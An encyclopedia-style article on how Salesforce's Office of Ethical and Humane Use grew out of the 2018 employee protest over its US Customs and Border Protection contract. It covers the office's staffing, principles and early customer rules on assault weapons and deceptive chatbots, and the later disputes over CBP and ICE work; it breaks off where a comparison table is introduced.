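# The Founding of Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use, 2018

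## The border agency contract and the employee letter of June 2018

Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells business software, announced the Office of Ethical and Humane Use in July 2018 to guide how people design, develop and use its technology. The office grew out of a dispute over the company's contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal agency that polices the country's borders. CBP agents had separated thousands of migrant children from their parents that May and June, and hundreds of Salesforce employees asked their chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider the company's work for the agency, but he kept the contract.

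Salesforce's main business is renting out customer relationship management software over the internet. Organisations use it to keep track of the people they deal with, such as buyers, job applicants or citizens with a complaint. Salesforce's *FY18 Stakeholder Impact Report* gave revenue of $10.5 billion for the year to January 2018 and a full-time staff of about 30,000. It also listed four core values that management expected everyone at the company to uphold: trust, customer success, innovation and equality.

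Salesforce had already taken political stands over equality. It campaigned for same-sex marriage in Australia in 2016 and 2017, citing its core value of equality. In 2015, Benioff had publicly attacked an Indiana bill that would have made it easier for businesses to discriminate against LGBT people, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Staff Ask CEO to Revisit Ties With Border Agency*. When employees invoked equality to oppose the CBP contract, they were asking management to apply the same principle to a paying customer.

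Workers at other technology companies were protesting too. Google employees had pushed the company to promise not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage. Microsoft employees objected to a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the separate agency that detains and deports people inside the country. Amazon employees objected to the sale of facial recognition to the police.

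### What the agency bought

Salesforce (2018) announced the CBP deal, which covered three products, in a press release on 6 March. Community Cloud, which organisations use to build online portals, would give current employees access to their onboarding documents, benefits and payroll. Salesforce Analytics dashboards would show recruiters how hiring was going by region and demographic group. Service Cloud, a tool for handling enquiries and cases, would process feedback from citizens and "drive efficiencies around how U.S. border activities are managed".

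Nearly all of this is personnel work. The only CBP official Salesforce quoted came from the agency's human resources office, and in the trade press, Washington Technology's *Salesforce tapped for CBP human resources work* (2018) also treated the deal as personnel work. The exception is the phrase about border activities. Salesforce did not explain which activities it meant, and much of the later dispute was about that phrase.

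Salesforce did not publish a price. The Quaker organisation AFSC, which campaigns against companies that supply immigration enforcement, later put the March award at $836,000, paid to the contractor Agility Technologies for planning, training and testing. That is less than 0.01 per cent of Salesforce's annual revenue. But Salesforce was seeking more government business at the time. In May its chief operating officer, Keith Block, had told analysts about its biggest public-sector deal yet, with the Department of Agriculture. If Salesforce dropped one federal agency over its conduct, it would have had to expect questions from the others.

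CBP had a pressing reason to buy recruiting software. In January 2017 President Trump ordered it to hire 5,000 more Border Patrol agents, and according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, it was struggling with attrition, competition from other police forces and a slow hiring process. CBP also awarded the consulting firm Accenture a much larger contract, worth $297 million, in November 2017 to recruit 7,500 agents and officers, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2018), the watchdog of CBP's parent department.

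### The letter

Two months after the press release, the Trump administration put its "zero tolerance" policy into effect, prosecuting parents who crossed the border illegally. While it lasted, Border Patrol agents took about 3,014 children from their families, by the Department of Homeland Security's own estimate, which appears in a later audit by its Office of Inspector General (2019). The auditors could not confirm the total because the records were too poor.

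Salesforce employees began circulating their letter the week Trump signed an order to stop family separations, and sent it to Benioff on Monday 25 June. More than 650 people, about 2 per cent of the workforce, signed it. Some of them spoke that day to Tony Prophet, the company's chief equality officer.

Gizmodo's *Salesforce Workers Urge CEO to ‘Re-Examine’ Work With Customs and Border Protection* includes the full text of the letter. The signers asked Salesforce to "re-examine" its contractual relationship with CBP and to speak out against the agency's practices. They did not ask for cancellation, although several news outlets reported that they had. They pointed out that Trump's order simply returned the country to detaining children together with their parents, which they also opposed. In the last paragraph, they called for a plan to examine the use of all Salesforce products and the extent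 to which people were using them for harm.

The employees argued that Salesforce remained responsible for its technology after selling it. "We cannot cede responsibility for the use of the technology we create", they wrote, especially when they had reason to believe that it was aiding practices so contrary to the company's values. Many had joined Salesforce because of its reputation for standing up to injustice, and they now felt complicit in injustice.

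The letter's weak point was its evidence. The signers were "particularly concerned" about Service Cloud but gave no instance of an agent using it in a separation. They drew the connection from the wording of the press release and the news from the border. They mostly asked questions, and this was a fair basis for doing so.

Emily Witt, one of the letter's authors, later described its purpose more broadly. In the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study prepared with Salesforce employees, Witt recalled asking the company to examine the use of all its products and to build "a foundation of care". The case study adds that Witt and the other authors, as designers and researchers, knew that a product's design shapes its use, so they wanted changes to product design and development as well as rules for customers. The 2018 letter includes the plan for examining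 products and the foundations of care, but no explicit request about design. Witt may well be reporting what the authors meant, but the account dates from four years later, when Salesforce had a team doing that work.

### Benioff's reply

In the company's first response, a spokesperson said Salesforce was not working with CBP "regarding the separation of families" and was "not aware" of the agency using any of its services for that purpose. Salesforce repeated both points on Twitter on 26 June.

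Benioff, who had been on holiday since 18 June, replied to staff in a memo the next day. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and Fortune ran its report as *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). Benioff called separating children from their families "immoral" and said he had personally given money to legal groups at the border and written to the White House to urge an end to the practice. He said he had "heard" the employees' concerns and was proud of them for organising. But he maintained that Salesforce's software had no part in the separations, and he would not reconsider the contract. On the same day, Block announced that Salesforce would give $1 million to organisations helping separated families and match employees' own donations.

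Benioff did only part of what the letter asked. He spoke out against the policy, though not against the agency, and he refused the re-examination. He based that refusal on a factual claim that a re-examination might have tested. The company also moved between saying "not aware of" and "not involved in", although the first is a much weaker claim.

On 8 July he added another defence in a tweet that Tech Monitor reproduced. He wrote that CBP was a customer and followed Salesforce's terms of service, that Salesforce had no agreement with ICE, and that he was proud of the men and women "who protect & serve our country every day". The remark about terms of service implied that a customer was in good standing if it kept to its contract, whatever else it did.

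### The picket, the refused donation and the customers

The next morning a few dozen people picketed Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. BuzzFeed News' *As Employees Protest Government Contracts, Tech Companies Deal With Security Concerns* reported that some were Salesforce employees. A local reporter found nobody who would identify themselves as an employee, according to Broke-Ass Stuart's *Salesforce Employees Join #TechWontBuildIt Fight*, and an organiser attributed this to fear of retaliation. The day before, the company's security team had emailed all staff telling them to guard their badges and not to talk to the media.

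A more awkward refusal came from RAICES, the Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services, which gives legal aid to migrants in Texas and was one of the groups that the $1 million was meant to help. On 8 July Salesforce offered it $250,000, which RAICES told HuffPost would have been the largest single donation in its 30-year history. Its executive director, Jonathan Ryan, turned the money down in a letter that RAICES made public on 19 July, and said the group would accept only if Salesforce cancelled the contract. Ryan said in KQED's *Immigrant Rights Group Turns Down $250,000 From Salesforce* that the money would have paid for several attorneys for a year or more. However, a Facebook appeal had just raised more than $20 million for RAICES, so it could refuse the donation more easily than most charities could.

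Ryan rejected Benioff's distinction. Nonprofit Quarterly's *RAICES Declines $250,000 Donation from Salesforce* (2018) quotes the letter at length. Ryan wrote that Salesforce's software was "an operational backbone for the agency", supporting everything "from recruiting more officers to managing vendors", and so directly supported CBP's policies whether or not it was used in separations. Ryan called saying otherwise "hair splitting". The letter was imprecise on one point, claiming that the software sold to CBP helped ICE to operate efficiently, although Benioff had denied any agreement with ICE.

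Salesforce's customers had also begun to complain. On 17 July more than 20 organisations that used its products, including Greenpeace and the media-policy group Free Press, published an open letter urging Benioff to drop the contract. Fight for the Future, the digital-rights group that helped to coordinate the letter, set out the case in *“Drop the contract!” Salesforce customers call on CEO Marc Benioff* (2018). In response to the objection that CBP would simply find another supplier, the signers argued that the political pressure would be enormous if every company with such a contract cancelled at once. This argument for collective action is probably right, but it doesn't settle what one company should do when most of the others keep their contracts.

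### Does hiring software make a supplier responsible?

Benioff's narrow claim, that CBP was not using Salesforce to separate families, holds up fairly well. The best evidence is the inspector general's November 2019 audit of how the agency had recorded the separations. According to *IG* (2019), Nextgov's news report on the audit, Border Patrol agents used a system called e3 that could not split a family's record, so they had to delete the family and re-enter its members as single adults and unaccompanied children. Some agents in Texas used Excel spreadsheets instead. The report does not mention Salesforce. This is weak evidence by itself because the auditors were not looking for Salesforce, but they were looking for the systems that tracked these children. The dates also support his claim, since CBP hired so slowly that recruiting software announced in March is very unlikely to have put agents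 at the border by May.

RAICES was making a different claim, about the agency as a whole, and here the hiring shortage matters a great deal. CBP did not lack orders or legal powers. It lacked people: in February 2019 the Border Patrol was still 6,927 agents below its target. A company that helps an agency to find its scarcest resource does more for enforcement than one that sells it furniture, and Salesforce had advertised that help in its own press release. The audit also undercuts the idea that administration is harmless background. Bad record-keeping kept some children from their parents for months. (It cuts the other way as well, since better software would have sent those children home sooner.)

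The argument on Benioff's side is that this reasoning has no obvious limit. If payroll software makes its maker complicit, then the agency's electricity supplier and the bank that pays its agents are complicit too. Judged by actual use, Excel was closer to the separations than anything Salesforce is known to have sold. CBP also inspects cargo and admits travellers, which also requires staff and payroll. The government, not Salesforce, set the separation policy, then withdrew it under public pressure and a court order. Benioff made only part of this case in public, but it is a serious one, and calling the software an "operational backbone" does not answer it.

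The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of non-binding standards from 2011, offer a middle course between the two positions. Principle 13 covers harms that a company causes or contributes to, and also harms "directly linked" to its products through a business relationship (Backer, 2025). John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, explained in a letter that a company directly linked to a harm should use whatever leverage it has over the party doing the harm, and try to gain more if it has too little (Ruggie, 2016). Ending the relationship must remain an option, above all where the abuses are severe and nothing improves in a reasonable time.

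Payroll and recruiting dashboards probably don't count as a direct link to family separation. Service Cloud is harder to dismiss, because Salesforce itself had tied it to managing the border. The sensible first step was to ask CBP how it was using Service Cloud, and to press the agency if the answer was bad. The 650 employees had requested something close to this. Benioff mentioned no such inquiry in his tweets or in the passages of the memo that Bloomberg published.

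Salesforce's products are a platform on which customers can build their own applications, so the purpose named in a first contract does not limit later ones. AFSC found that CBP bought more than $48 million of Salesforce licences later in 2018, with related contracts for using the platform "throughout CBP". By November 2025 agency officials were describing Salesforce as "an instrumental platform" for applications that support CBP's mission, in a procurement forecast listed as HigherGov's *Enterprise Cloud Customer Relationship Management Platform (ECCRMP)*. Nobody signing the letter in June 2018 could have known this, but it suggests that their least noticed request, for a standing plan to examine how customers used the products, fitted the problem best.

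*Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation* (Bach, 2018) reported on 20 July that the company had shown no willingness to review the contract. The contract was still in force at the end of the month. By then, Benioff had announced that a new office would take up such questions.

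## Announcing, placing and staffing the office, July 2018 to January 2019

The July date for Benioff's announcement comes from the World Economic Forum's 2022 case study, which gives no day and quotes nothing he said that month. Its endnote for the announcement cites an August 2020 Salesforce article that gives only the year.

July fits the other evidence, though. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff was due back from holiday on 15 July. On 29 August he told investors that discussions "over the past few weeks" had raised larger questions about how the company's values applied to the use of technology. He probably told employees about the office in the second half of July and investors about a month later.

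Benioff made the August statement on a quarterly earnings call, and transcripts differ on whether he said the new officer had already been appointed. In StatementDog's *賽富時 (CRM) 2019 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, he starts to say "We have" and corrects himself to "we're appointing a new officer", who would form the office. AllMind AI's *CRM Q2 2019 Earnings Call* has "We have appointed a new officer". The trade site CIO Dive wrongly reported that Salesforce had already hired someone to lead the office. A month later the company was still recruiting, and Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer, was in charge for the time being, according to CIO Australia's *Marc Benioff calls for “ethical and humane use of technology”* (2018).

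Benioff presented the office to a much bigger audience on 25 September, in his opening keynote at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco. On 10 December Salesforce (2018) announced that it had hired Paula Goldman as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer. She started on 7 January 2019.

The office therefore went about five months without a permanent head, which is probably why people often date it to late 2018. Salesforce also encouraged the later date. Its article for the World Economic Forum's January 2019 meeting in Davos introduced the new office only after describing how the company had listened to employees, talked to outside experts and surveyed consumers. The survey dates from October, so anyone relying on the article would place the founding after that.

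The 2022 case study is the fullest account of these months, but Salesforce was heavily involved in producing it. Two of the four lead authors, Rayce Smallwood and Christina Zhang, worked on the company's ethics team. The other two came from the Forum and from Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The study also quotes Zhang praising the company's "great investments" in the team. Salesforce sat on the steering committee of the Forum project that published the study, and paid for two full-time employees to lead that project. All of this is in the case study. It is a reasonable source for titles, procedures and the rough order of events, but a poor one for judging whether the office worked, since everyone it quotes on that subject was a Salesforce employee.

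### Benioff's reasons

On the August call, Benioff presented the office as a response to changes across the industry. He said the industry had "reached an inflection point" and needed "a strong set of guiding values". He also said technology was "not inherently good or bad" and that what mattered was what people did with it. He talked about recent progress in artificial intelligence and did not mention CBP in his prepared remarks. A few minutes earlier, Keith Block, newly promoted to co-chief executive, had told the same investors that the Department of Agriculture had again significantly expanded its use of Salesforce.

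Benioff also had a more practical reason, according to the case study. He often said he did not want to play "ethics whack-a-mole", dealing with each controversy separately wherever in the business it arose. A central office could spot problems early and work on them in one place.

That is a good argument for having an office, but it doesn't bear on whether to keep the CBP contract. Creating the office met the employees' request for a wider plan but not their request to re-examine CBP, though Benioff hinted at some kind of review. In a July tweet quoted in MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer*, he wrote that employees had asked him to review how CBP used Salesforce and that "I included them". He did not say what the review covered or whether anyone had asked CBP any questions.

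At Dreamforce he spoke about values for 20 minutes, straight to the camera instead of walking around as he usually did. He proposed "a structured conversation" with outside advisers, "pundits and philosophers", about whether the company's work was ethical and humane. Computer Weekly's *Dreamforce 18* (2018) reported that he mentioned the "newly established" office and argued that every technology company must be accountable for its moral values. He warned that executives, employees and customers would walk out of companies that did not listen.

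Outside the conference centre, activists from Fight for the Future and the Latino campaign group Mijente had put up a cage with a sign calling it a detention centre "powered by Salesforce". Vanian (2018) pointed out in *Salesforce Co-CEO Marc Benioff Distances Himself From the ‘Techlash’* that Benioff's keynote did not address their criticism of the contract. Some of Salesforce's customers had made the same criticism in July, so by Benioff's own test he had good reason to listen to them.

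Benioff also told CNN at the conference that the office would deal with cases where people used the company's products in ways that did not fit its values. He said, "I don't trust the industry to self-regulate", and called on the government to step in, according to a summary of the interview from December (Salesforce, 2018). He was thinking mainly of Facebook and privacy, but an ethics office that a company sets up, pays for and can overrule is also a form of self-regulation.

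A year later Benioff was blunter. He told The Verge (2019) that he had created the office because "I can't wash my hands of what people do with my product". He was promoting *Trailblazer*, his book about business and values, which also covers the CBP dispute. In July 2018 his defence had been that CBP was following the terms of service, but the reason he now gave was very close to what employees had written to him that June.

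### Inside the Office of Equality

Salesforce placed the new unit in its Office of Equality, under Prophet, who reported to Benioff. The placement made sense because the employees' complaint had been about equality and some of them had already taken it to Prophet. It gave the team what the case study calls a "direct line to the CEO". Zhang recalled that the team also had direct contact with the board of directors and visibility among the whole staff.

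Goldman joined as a vice-president and, according to the company's announcement, reported to Prophet, which put her two steps below Benioff. Principia Advisory, an ethics consultancy that Salesforce hired to help, nevertheless described the new unit as a "C-suite office" in *Pioneering technology, responsibly*.

The office's main weakness was its distance from the people who built the software. They worked in a separate organisation for technology, marketing and products, as did two groups whose work overlapped with the office's. The ethical AI practice that Kathy Baxter had been building since 2016 was part of the AI research team, and the product accessibility staff were part of the user experience team. In 2018 the office could recommend rules for customers, but it had no regular part in designing or releasing products until Salesforce moved it into the product organisation.

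Prophet was also in an awkward position, setting up the office that would judge how customers used the software while meeting opponents of the company's most controversial customer. Activists described one such meeting in Latino Rebels' *Here’s the Story of How Salesforce Tried to Silence Activists* (2018), an opinion piece from early December, and complained that Prophet had kept them waiting for 45 minutes. By then Border Patrol agents had fired tear gas at families on the border, and the activists accused Salesforce of helping the government hire such agents. RAICES had made the same argument in July, and the new office had not yet answered it.

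### The mandate

Salesforce has described the office's mandate in several ways. On the August 2018 call, Benioff talked mostly about the industry, saying the company would work with employees, customers, partners and experts to "encourage, promote and publish and implement industry standards, guidelines and living frameworks". Under the December announcement, which focused on Salesforce itself, Goldman would develop "a strategic framework for the ethical and humane use of technology across Salesforce".

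In the broadest wording, from the August 2020 article, the office has a mandate to ensure that the company's technology "was used to help, not harm, society" and to "uphold the basic human rights of every human being". The case study uses nearly the same words, but describes a mandate given to Prophet to create a structure that would achieve this.

Goldman could write a framework without turning away a customer, but to ensure that nobody used Salesforce's software to harm society, she would have needed the power to find out what customers were doing and to cut some of them off. None of these statements gives the office that power, or the power to stop a product.

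Salesforce's public training unit, *Meet the Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology*, divides the work more concretely into three parts: understanding the direct impact of the products and deciding what limits to put on customers' use, building ethics into product design, and working with other organisations to improve practice across the industry. Most of the early work was on the first part. On its current website, Salesforce describes the office as guiding how the company itself designs, develops and deploys technology. This description omits customers' use of the products, which was the subject of the original complaint.

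### Principles and surveys

Goldman later acknowledged that the company's four core values "weren't specific enough" for difficult situations. Someone could cite customer success to argue for keeping the CBP contract and equality to argue for dropping it.

A few members of the Office of Equality and the consultants therefore set out to write principles specifically about the use of technology. They began with existing human rights documents, among them the UN's two main covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. From these they made a shortlist. Salesforce then sent a survey to all 30,000 employees asking them to rank the candidates, and this produced five guiding principles:

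- **Human rights:** the direct use of Salesforce technology should uphold equal and inalienable protections.
- **Privacy:** products should enable customers to protect individuals' data.
- **Safety:** Salesforce should protect people from direct harm resulting from its technology.
- **Honesty:** nobody should use the technology to knowingly spread disinformation or conspiracy theories.
- **Inclusion:** people should have equal access to technology.

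Salesforce's first and third principles apply only to direct use or direct harm, while the UN Guiding Principles also cover harm linked to a company only through its customers. Recruiting software for CBP is fairly easy to defend under Salesforce's principles, since processing a job application does not directly hurt anyone. The principles therefore tend to support Benioff's position in his disagreement with RAICES. However, this wording comes from the 2022 case study, and the 2018 text may have been different. The current training unit lists transparency, mostly about AI, instead of honesty, so Salesforce has changed the list at least once.

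The case study's timeline puts "ethical use principles and framework" in August 2018 but the employee survey in October, and employees can't have ranked the principles in October if Salesforce had settled them in August. Most likely, the team had a shortlist and a draft framework by August and settled on the final five principles after the survey. Goldman recalled finding a framework "shaped by our employees" when she arrived in January, so the team must have finished a version by then.

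How much the employees shaped the principles is uncertain. According to the training unit, they "ultimately decided" the principles. In the 2020 article, Goldman described the survey as only one source, alongside the company's leaders, its advisory council and outside consultation. Her account is easier to believe, since the employees were ranking a list that other people had written. The case study gives the number of employees who received the survey but not how many answered it.

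Principia says it tested the principles on some of Salesforce's "live business decisions" but does not name them, so it is unclear whether the CBP contract was among them. It concludes that Salesforce can now handle such questions "with confidence and consistency", but Principia was advertising its own services, and some of its sentences match the case study almost word for word.

Salesforce also surveyed about 2,400 US consumers in October, and 93 per cent said that companies had a responsibility to look beyond profit and improve society. Seventy-two per cent wanted their own employer to advocate for human rights, and 69 per cent wanted the same from companies they bought from. According to the Davos article, 51 per cent were more worried about the ethics of technology than a year earlier, while 81 per cent believed that emerging technologies could make the world better.

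These results are weak evidence for what the case study calls a "clear business case" for the office. People can easily tell a pollster that companies should do good, and the published figures don't show whether anyone would pay more or change supplier as a result. Besides, Salesforce sells mainly to organisations, and a government agency choosing recruiting software may care very little what shoppers think of the supplier.

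### The advisory council

Salesforce set up its Ethical Use Advisory Council in the office's first few months, according to the 2020 article. The council must have existed before 10 December, when the company mentioned that Goldman had served on it. Salesforce picks front-line employees and executives from different parts of the business to serve on the council, and invites outside experts, including human rights advocates, AI ethics researchers and people from universities and non-governmental organisations.

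Salesforce pays the council's outside members and any employee members below the rank of vice-president. Without pay, the seats would tend to go to people whose employers could spare them, but paying the outside critics means they earn money from the company they are supposed to criticise. According to the case study, Salesforce has made clear that the payments should not affect members' ability to hold it accountable, but this assurance does not safeguard their independence.

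The full council meets every quarter, and smaller groups of members meet more often on urgent or specialised questions. The office decides which concerns to bring to the council, does the research and asks for comments. Rachel Gillum, who helped manage the council, said that members "don't always agree" and that their debates helped the office catch weaknesses in its proposals.

The council only advises the office, helping it form a recommendation that goes to the company's co-chief executives for a final decision. When Goldman arrived, they were Benioff, who had refused to reconsider the CBP contract, and Block, who had been promoting the company's growth in government work. The council could object to a customer through the office, but it could not overrule them. The case study mentions no duty to publish the council's advice, so outsiders might not learn if the two men rejected it.

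The technology columnist Rob Enderle anticipated this problem before Salesforce hired anyone. In *Crisis in Tech*, Enderle (2018) compared chief ethics officers with the chief risk officers whom companies had appointed about a decade earlier. The risk officers had "responsibility but no real authority", he wrote, and ended up as "sacrificial goats". (He believed that Benioff had already hired his ethics officer, two months after the confusing earnings call.) The comparison fairly describes the ethics officer's formal powers. But the office could still have considerable informal influence, because Benioff had promoted it to investors and a Dreamforce audience and would have been embarrassed to be seen ignoring it.

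### The first staff

Until January 2019 the office consisted of Prophet, a few people from the Office of Equality and the consultants. Zhang called it a "small, scrappy team dedicated to making order out of ambiguity". Besides working on the principles and surveys, it hosted a meeting on responsible technology with the World Economic Forum in November 2018. The meeting began the partnership that later produced the case study.

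Neither the 2020 article nor the case study gives the early office's headcount or each person's start date. According to the article, by August 2020 Gillum was a director of the office, Rob Katz was a senior director, and Baxter was still in charge of the ethical AI practice.

Emily Witt, who helped write the June 2018 letter protesting the CBP contract, appears in the same article as a senior user researcher, explaining how product teams could grade the risks of a new feature and hold it back until they had fixed it. The letter had asked for a plan to examine the company's products, and this work was a chance to carry one out, though a cynic would say that Salesforce had absorbed a critic. It did not give Witt any more say over the contract.

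Goldman came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, set up to pursue social aims. She had led its work on impact investing, which seeks social benefits as well as profits, and then its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. Before that she had managed businesses, including an affordable private school in rural India. Her doctoral dissertation at Harvard was about how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. She was one of the first outside members of the advisory council, where Prophet was "immediately impressed" by her leadership.

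Goldman already knew the company's problems from her time on the council when she took the job, and she had for years regarded Salesforce "as a leader in ethical business". The company's announcement did not mention the border agency or the protests, but journalists connected them to her appointment. Pulse Nigeria's *Salesforce is hiring its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use officer* linked the appointment to a year of protests by technology workers, and MediaPost predicted that the CBP contract was likely to come up in her new job. According to the case study, Goldman's first task was to build a team and define its remit, so she still had to work out the office's purpose six months after Benioff announced it.

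## The first rulings on customers: weapons, bots and immigration agencies

The office's earliest work was on what customers could do with the company's software. By August 2020 the company was crediting the office's methods with two new rules. Retailers could not use Salesforce's e-commerce software to sell assault weapons to private individuals, and no customer could pass off a chatbot as a human. Salesforce announced no comparable rule for immigration agencies, and CBP's later purchases from the company far exceeded the contract that employees had protested.

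### From a concern to a rule

The fullest description of the procedure is in the World Economic Forum's 2022 case study, and the office may have worked somewhat differently in 2019. A case begins when the office's own researchers spot a problem or an employee reports one. Employees can send an email, post in a Slack channel, ask for a one-to-one consultation or use Ethicspoint, a confidential portal the office shares with the legal team. Salesforce claimed in 2020 that "all stakeholders" could report concerns, although one of the channels it listed was a page on its internal social network.

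The policy staff then triage the report. They consider how many people the problem could harm and how badly, and check whether an existing policy or another team can deal with it. If there is no precedent, they run focus groups and listening sessions, interview people in depth, and consult advocacy groups and outside experts. Salesforce says they also look at opposing views before they recommend anything.

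Next they take a recommendation to a subcommittee of the advisory council, which comments on it and asks for more information. Consensus usually takes several meetings and further research. The company's top executives then decide whether to approve the recommendation. If they do, the office works with sales, legal and government affairs staff to change the acceptable use policy, which sets the contract rules on what customers may not do. Together they also tell the customers the change may affect.

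Five questions guide the investigation:

1. How directly is the use of Salesforce's technology linked to the harm?
2. How strongly does that use conflict with the company's values or guiding principles?
3. How far would action by Salesforce resolve or reduce the harm?
4. What legal and political issues arise around the world?
5. What are other leading technology companies doing?

The case study doesn't weight these questions, so two people could agree on all five answers and still disagree about what to do. The last question favours caution, because a company that looks to its rivals before acting will seldom act first. None of the five questions covers what a rule would cost Salesforce, though the executives who decide can hardly ignore that.

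### Assault weapons

The weapons rule became official on 11 April 2019, three months after Goldman started, according to TechYes' *Salesforce ban retail customers selling semi automatic guns rifles*, a copy of a Verge article. The Washington Post drew wider attention to the rule in May with a story that the Daily Herald also ran as *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*.

Futurum Group's *Salesforce Takes a Very Public Stand Against Guns* quotes the clause, which began "Worldwide, customers may not use a Service to transact online sales of" certain firearms and accessories "to private citizens". It covered automatic firearms and many semi-automatic ones. Under the version of the policy dated 8 July 2025, the ban applies to semi-automatic firearms that take a detachable magazine and have at least one listed feature, such as a folding stock or a flash suppressor, and to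 those with a fixed magazine that holds more than 10 rounds (Salesforce, 2025). It also covers 3D-printed guns and parts such as high-capacity magazines. It does not cover ordinary pistols, most bolt-action hunting rifles, or sales to police forces and armies.

The 2019 clause covered only online sales made through Salesforce, so a retailer could apparently have sold military-style rifles over the counter and kept the software for its other goods. This was narrower than the Post's summary of the company's message to retailers, which was that they had to give up either the rifles or the software. The 2025 version closes much of this gap by forbidding customers to use a service to "commercially advertise or sell" the weapons.

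Salesforce told the Post that the rule affected all new customers and "a small number of existing customers when their current contracts expire", but would not name them. The newspaper pointed to Camping World, a retailer whose Gander Outdoors business sold semi-automatic firearms. Salesforce was promoting Camping World on its website as a leading customer. Tom Roderick, an analyst at Stifel Nicolaus, estimated that the retailer spent more than $1 million a year on the e-commerce software. Moving to another supplier could have cost it twice that.

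Mark Oliva of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, a firearms trade group, called such rules "corporate-policy virtue signaling" and said they discriminated against gun owners, whose rights the Second Amendment protects. This is a weak legal argument, since the amendment restrains governments and not software suppliers. Oliva's complaint about the "chilling effect" of a company as large as Salesforce was stronger. Few shoppers have heard of Salesforce, yet it can influence what shops sell because its software is so expensive to replace. It was also restricting sales that many legislatures had chosen to allow.

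A Salesforce spokesperson said it had changed its policy after "carefully reviewing similar policies in the industry" and talking to people inside and outside the company, according to Fox Business' *Salesforce says some firearms can no longer be sold using company software*. Shopify, a rival in e-commerce software, had adopted a similar ban in 2018.

The office's role in this rule is unclear. The Post could not establish whether Goldman had helped to write it, but Salesforce's 2020 article attributes it to the office's framework and the case study attributes it to the advisory council. Three months is a short time for the research, several subcommittee meetings and executive approval, so the work probably began before Goldman arrived or followed a quicker procedure. Benioff also needed little persuading. In February 2018, the day after the mass shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida,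 he had tweeted that the AR-15 was the country's most popular rifle and added, "Ban it." His approval of the rule is therefore little evidence of how he would treat advice he disliked.

### Bots

Salesforce wrote in its 2020 article that customers may not use bots in a way that misleads people into thinking they are dealing with a human. It gave no date for the rule and named no customer that had to change anything. The rule was much easier to accept than the one on weapons, because a business can comply by labelling its chatbot, without giving up a product line, and the link to harm is plain when the deception happens through Salesforce's own tool.

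The general policy of July 2025 has no clause about bots, though it forbids customers from impersonating another person. It also incorporates a separate AI policy, which is more likely to contain a rule about bots. When Salesforce updated the AI policy in August 2023, CIO Dive reported that the policy barred customers from using AI to automate decisions with legal effects, which could affect immigration agencies.

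### CBP after 2018

CBP's use of Salesforce grew quickly after the protests. AFSC calculates that the agency spent $100.7 million on Salesforce products and services between 2018 and June 2021, not counting the Unified Immigration Portal. Deloitte, a consulting firm, began work on the portal for CBP in 2019 and built it on Salesforce's platform. It lets CBP, ICE, the health department and other agencies share information about migrants as they move through the immigration system. By February 2021, according to GAO auditors, officials were using it to track unaccompanied children from when agents apprehended them until they reached a shelter.

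The portal weakens two of Benioff's 2018 defences. He had said that Salesforce had no agreement with ICE, but ICE now shared information through a system built on Salesforce's software. He had also said that the software had no part in separating families, but the portal handled the records of unaccompanied children. Handling those records is not the same as separating families, and better records may well have helped some of the children.

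Procurement records show that the business continued after that. CBP ordered Salesforce support worth up to $5.3 million from the contractor Steampunk in April 2023, according to HigherGov. It placed another order with Steampunk in August 2024, worth up to $6.5 million and running to 29 September 2026. A later forecast of CBP's contracts mentioned a growing backlog of requests for new applications. The World Economic Forum case study called the CBP contract "ongoing" in 2022, and its account of how the office began does not describe any review of the contract.

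### The offer to ICE

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Salesforce had also been seeking work from ICE. Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* summarises the internal documents that the Times obtained. A five-page memo of 26 August explained why Salesforce was well placed to help the agency hire 10,000 officers and agents and nearly triple its workforce. A spreadsheet listed possible ICE contracts, and a presentation showed how AI could help analyse information from the agency's tip line. The memo was apparently a reply to an ICE request for proposals, according to SFist's *Another Clue About Marc Benioff's Trumpy Turn* (2025).

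Salesforce confirmed that the documents were genuine but declined to comment in detail, The American Bazaar reported. The company said that it had worked with the Obama and Biden administrations and that other technology companies were also helping ICE. Salesforce was now offering to sell faster recruiting, which RAICES had objected to in 2018.

The AI policy might have limited the tip-line work. Software that decided by itself whom agents should detain would seem to be automating a decision with legal effects. If it only sorted tips for an officer to read, it would probably be allowed, even though the sorting could determine whom the officer visited.

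The dispute resumed in February 2026, when Benioff joked to international employees at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building monitoring them. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter in response, according to a CNBC count repeated in HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026). The signers said they were "deeply troubled" by reports of the offer to ICE. They wanted Benioff to denounce the agency, cancel any pending offers to it and set clear limits on how customers could use the products, according to Particle News' *Salesforce Staff Press Benioff Over ICE Jokes With 1,400-Signature Letter*.

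TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reported that the authors planned to deliver the letter that Friday, 13 February. Salesforce had by then made no public statement about the jokes or the demands, though it had cut the ICE remarks from the internal recording of Benioff's speech. Rob Seaman, the general manager of its messaging product Slack, told staff that he could not defend or explain the remarks. Under similar pressure, the French technology company Capgemini went much further and announced that it would sell the US subsidiary that held its ICE contract, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026).

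There is no public sign that anyone consulted the office or its council about the offer to ICE, or that ICE accepted it. Goldman was still in her post in September 2026, when she published *Manage the Machine*, a book about using AI at work. That month Salesforce was adding Nvidia and OpenAI technology to Missionforce, its year-old AI business for defence customers, according to *Salesforce is expanding its Missionforce defense AI agent platform* (Moore, 2026).

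### Two cases, five questions

Salesforce has not published its answers to the five questions for any case. The table below illustrates how someone outside the company might answer them for the weapons rule and for the CBP contract as it stood in 2018.

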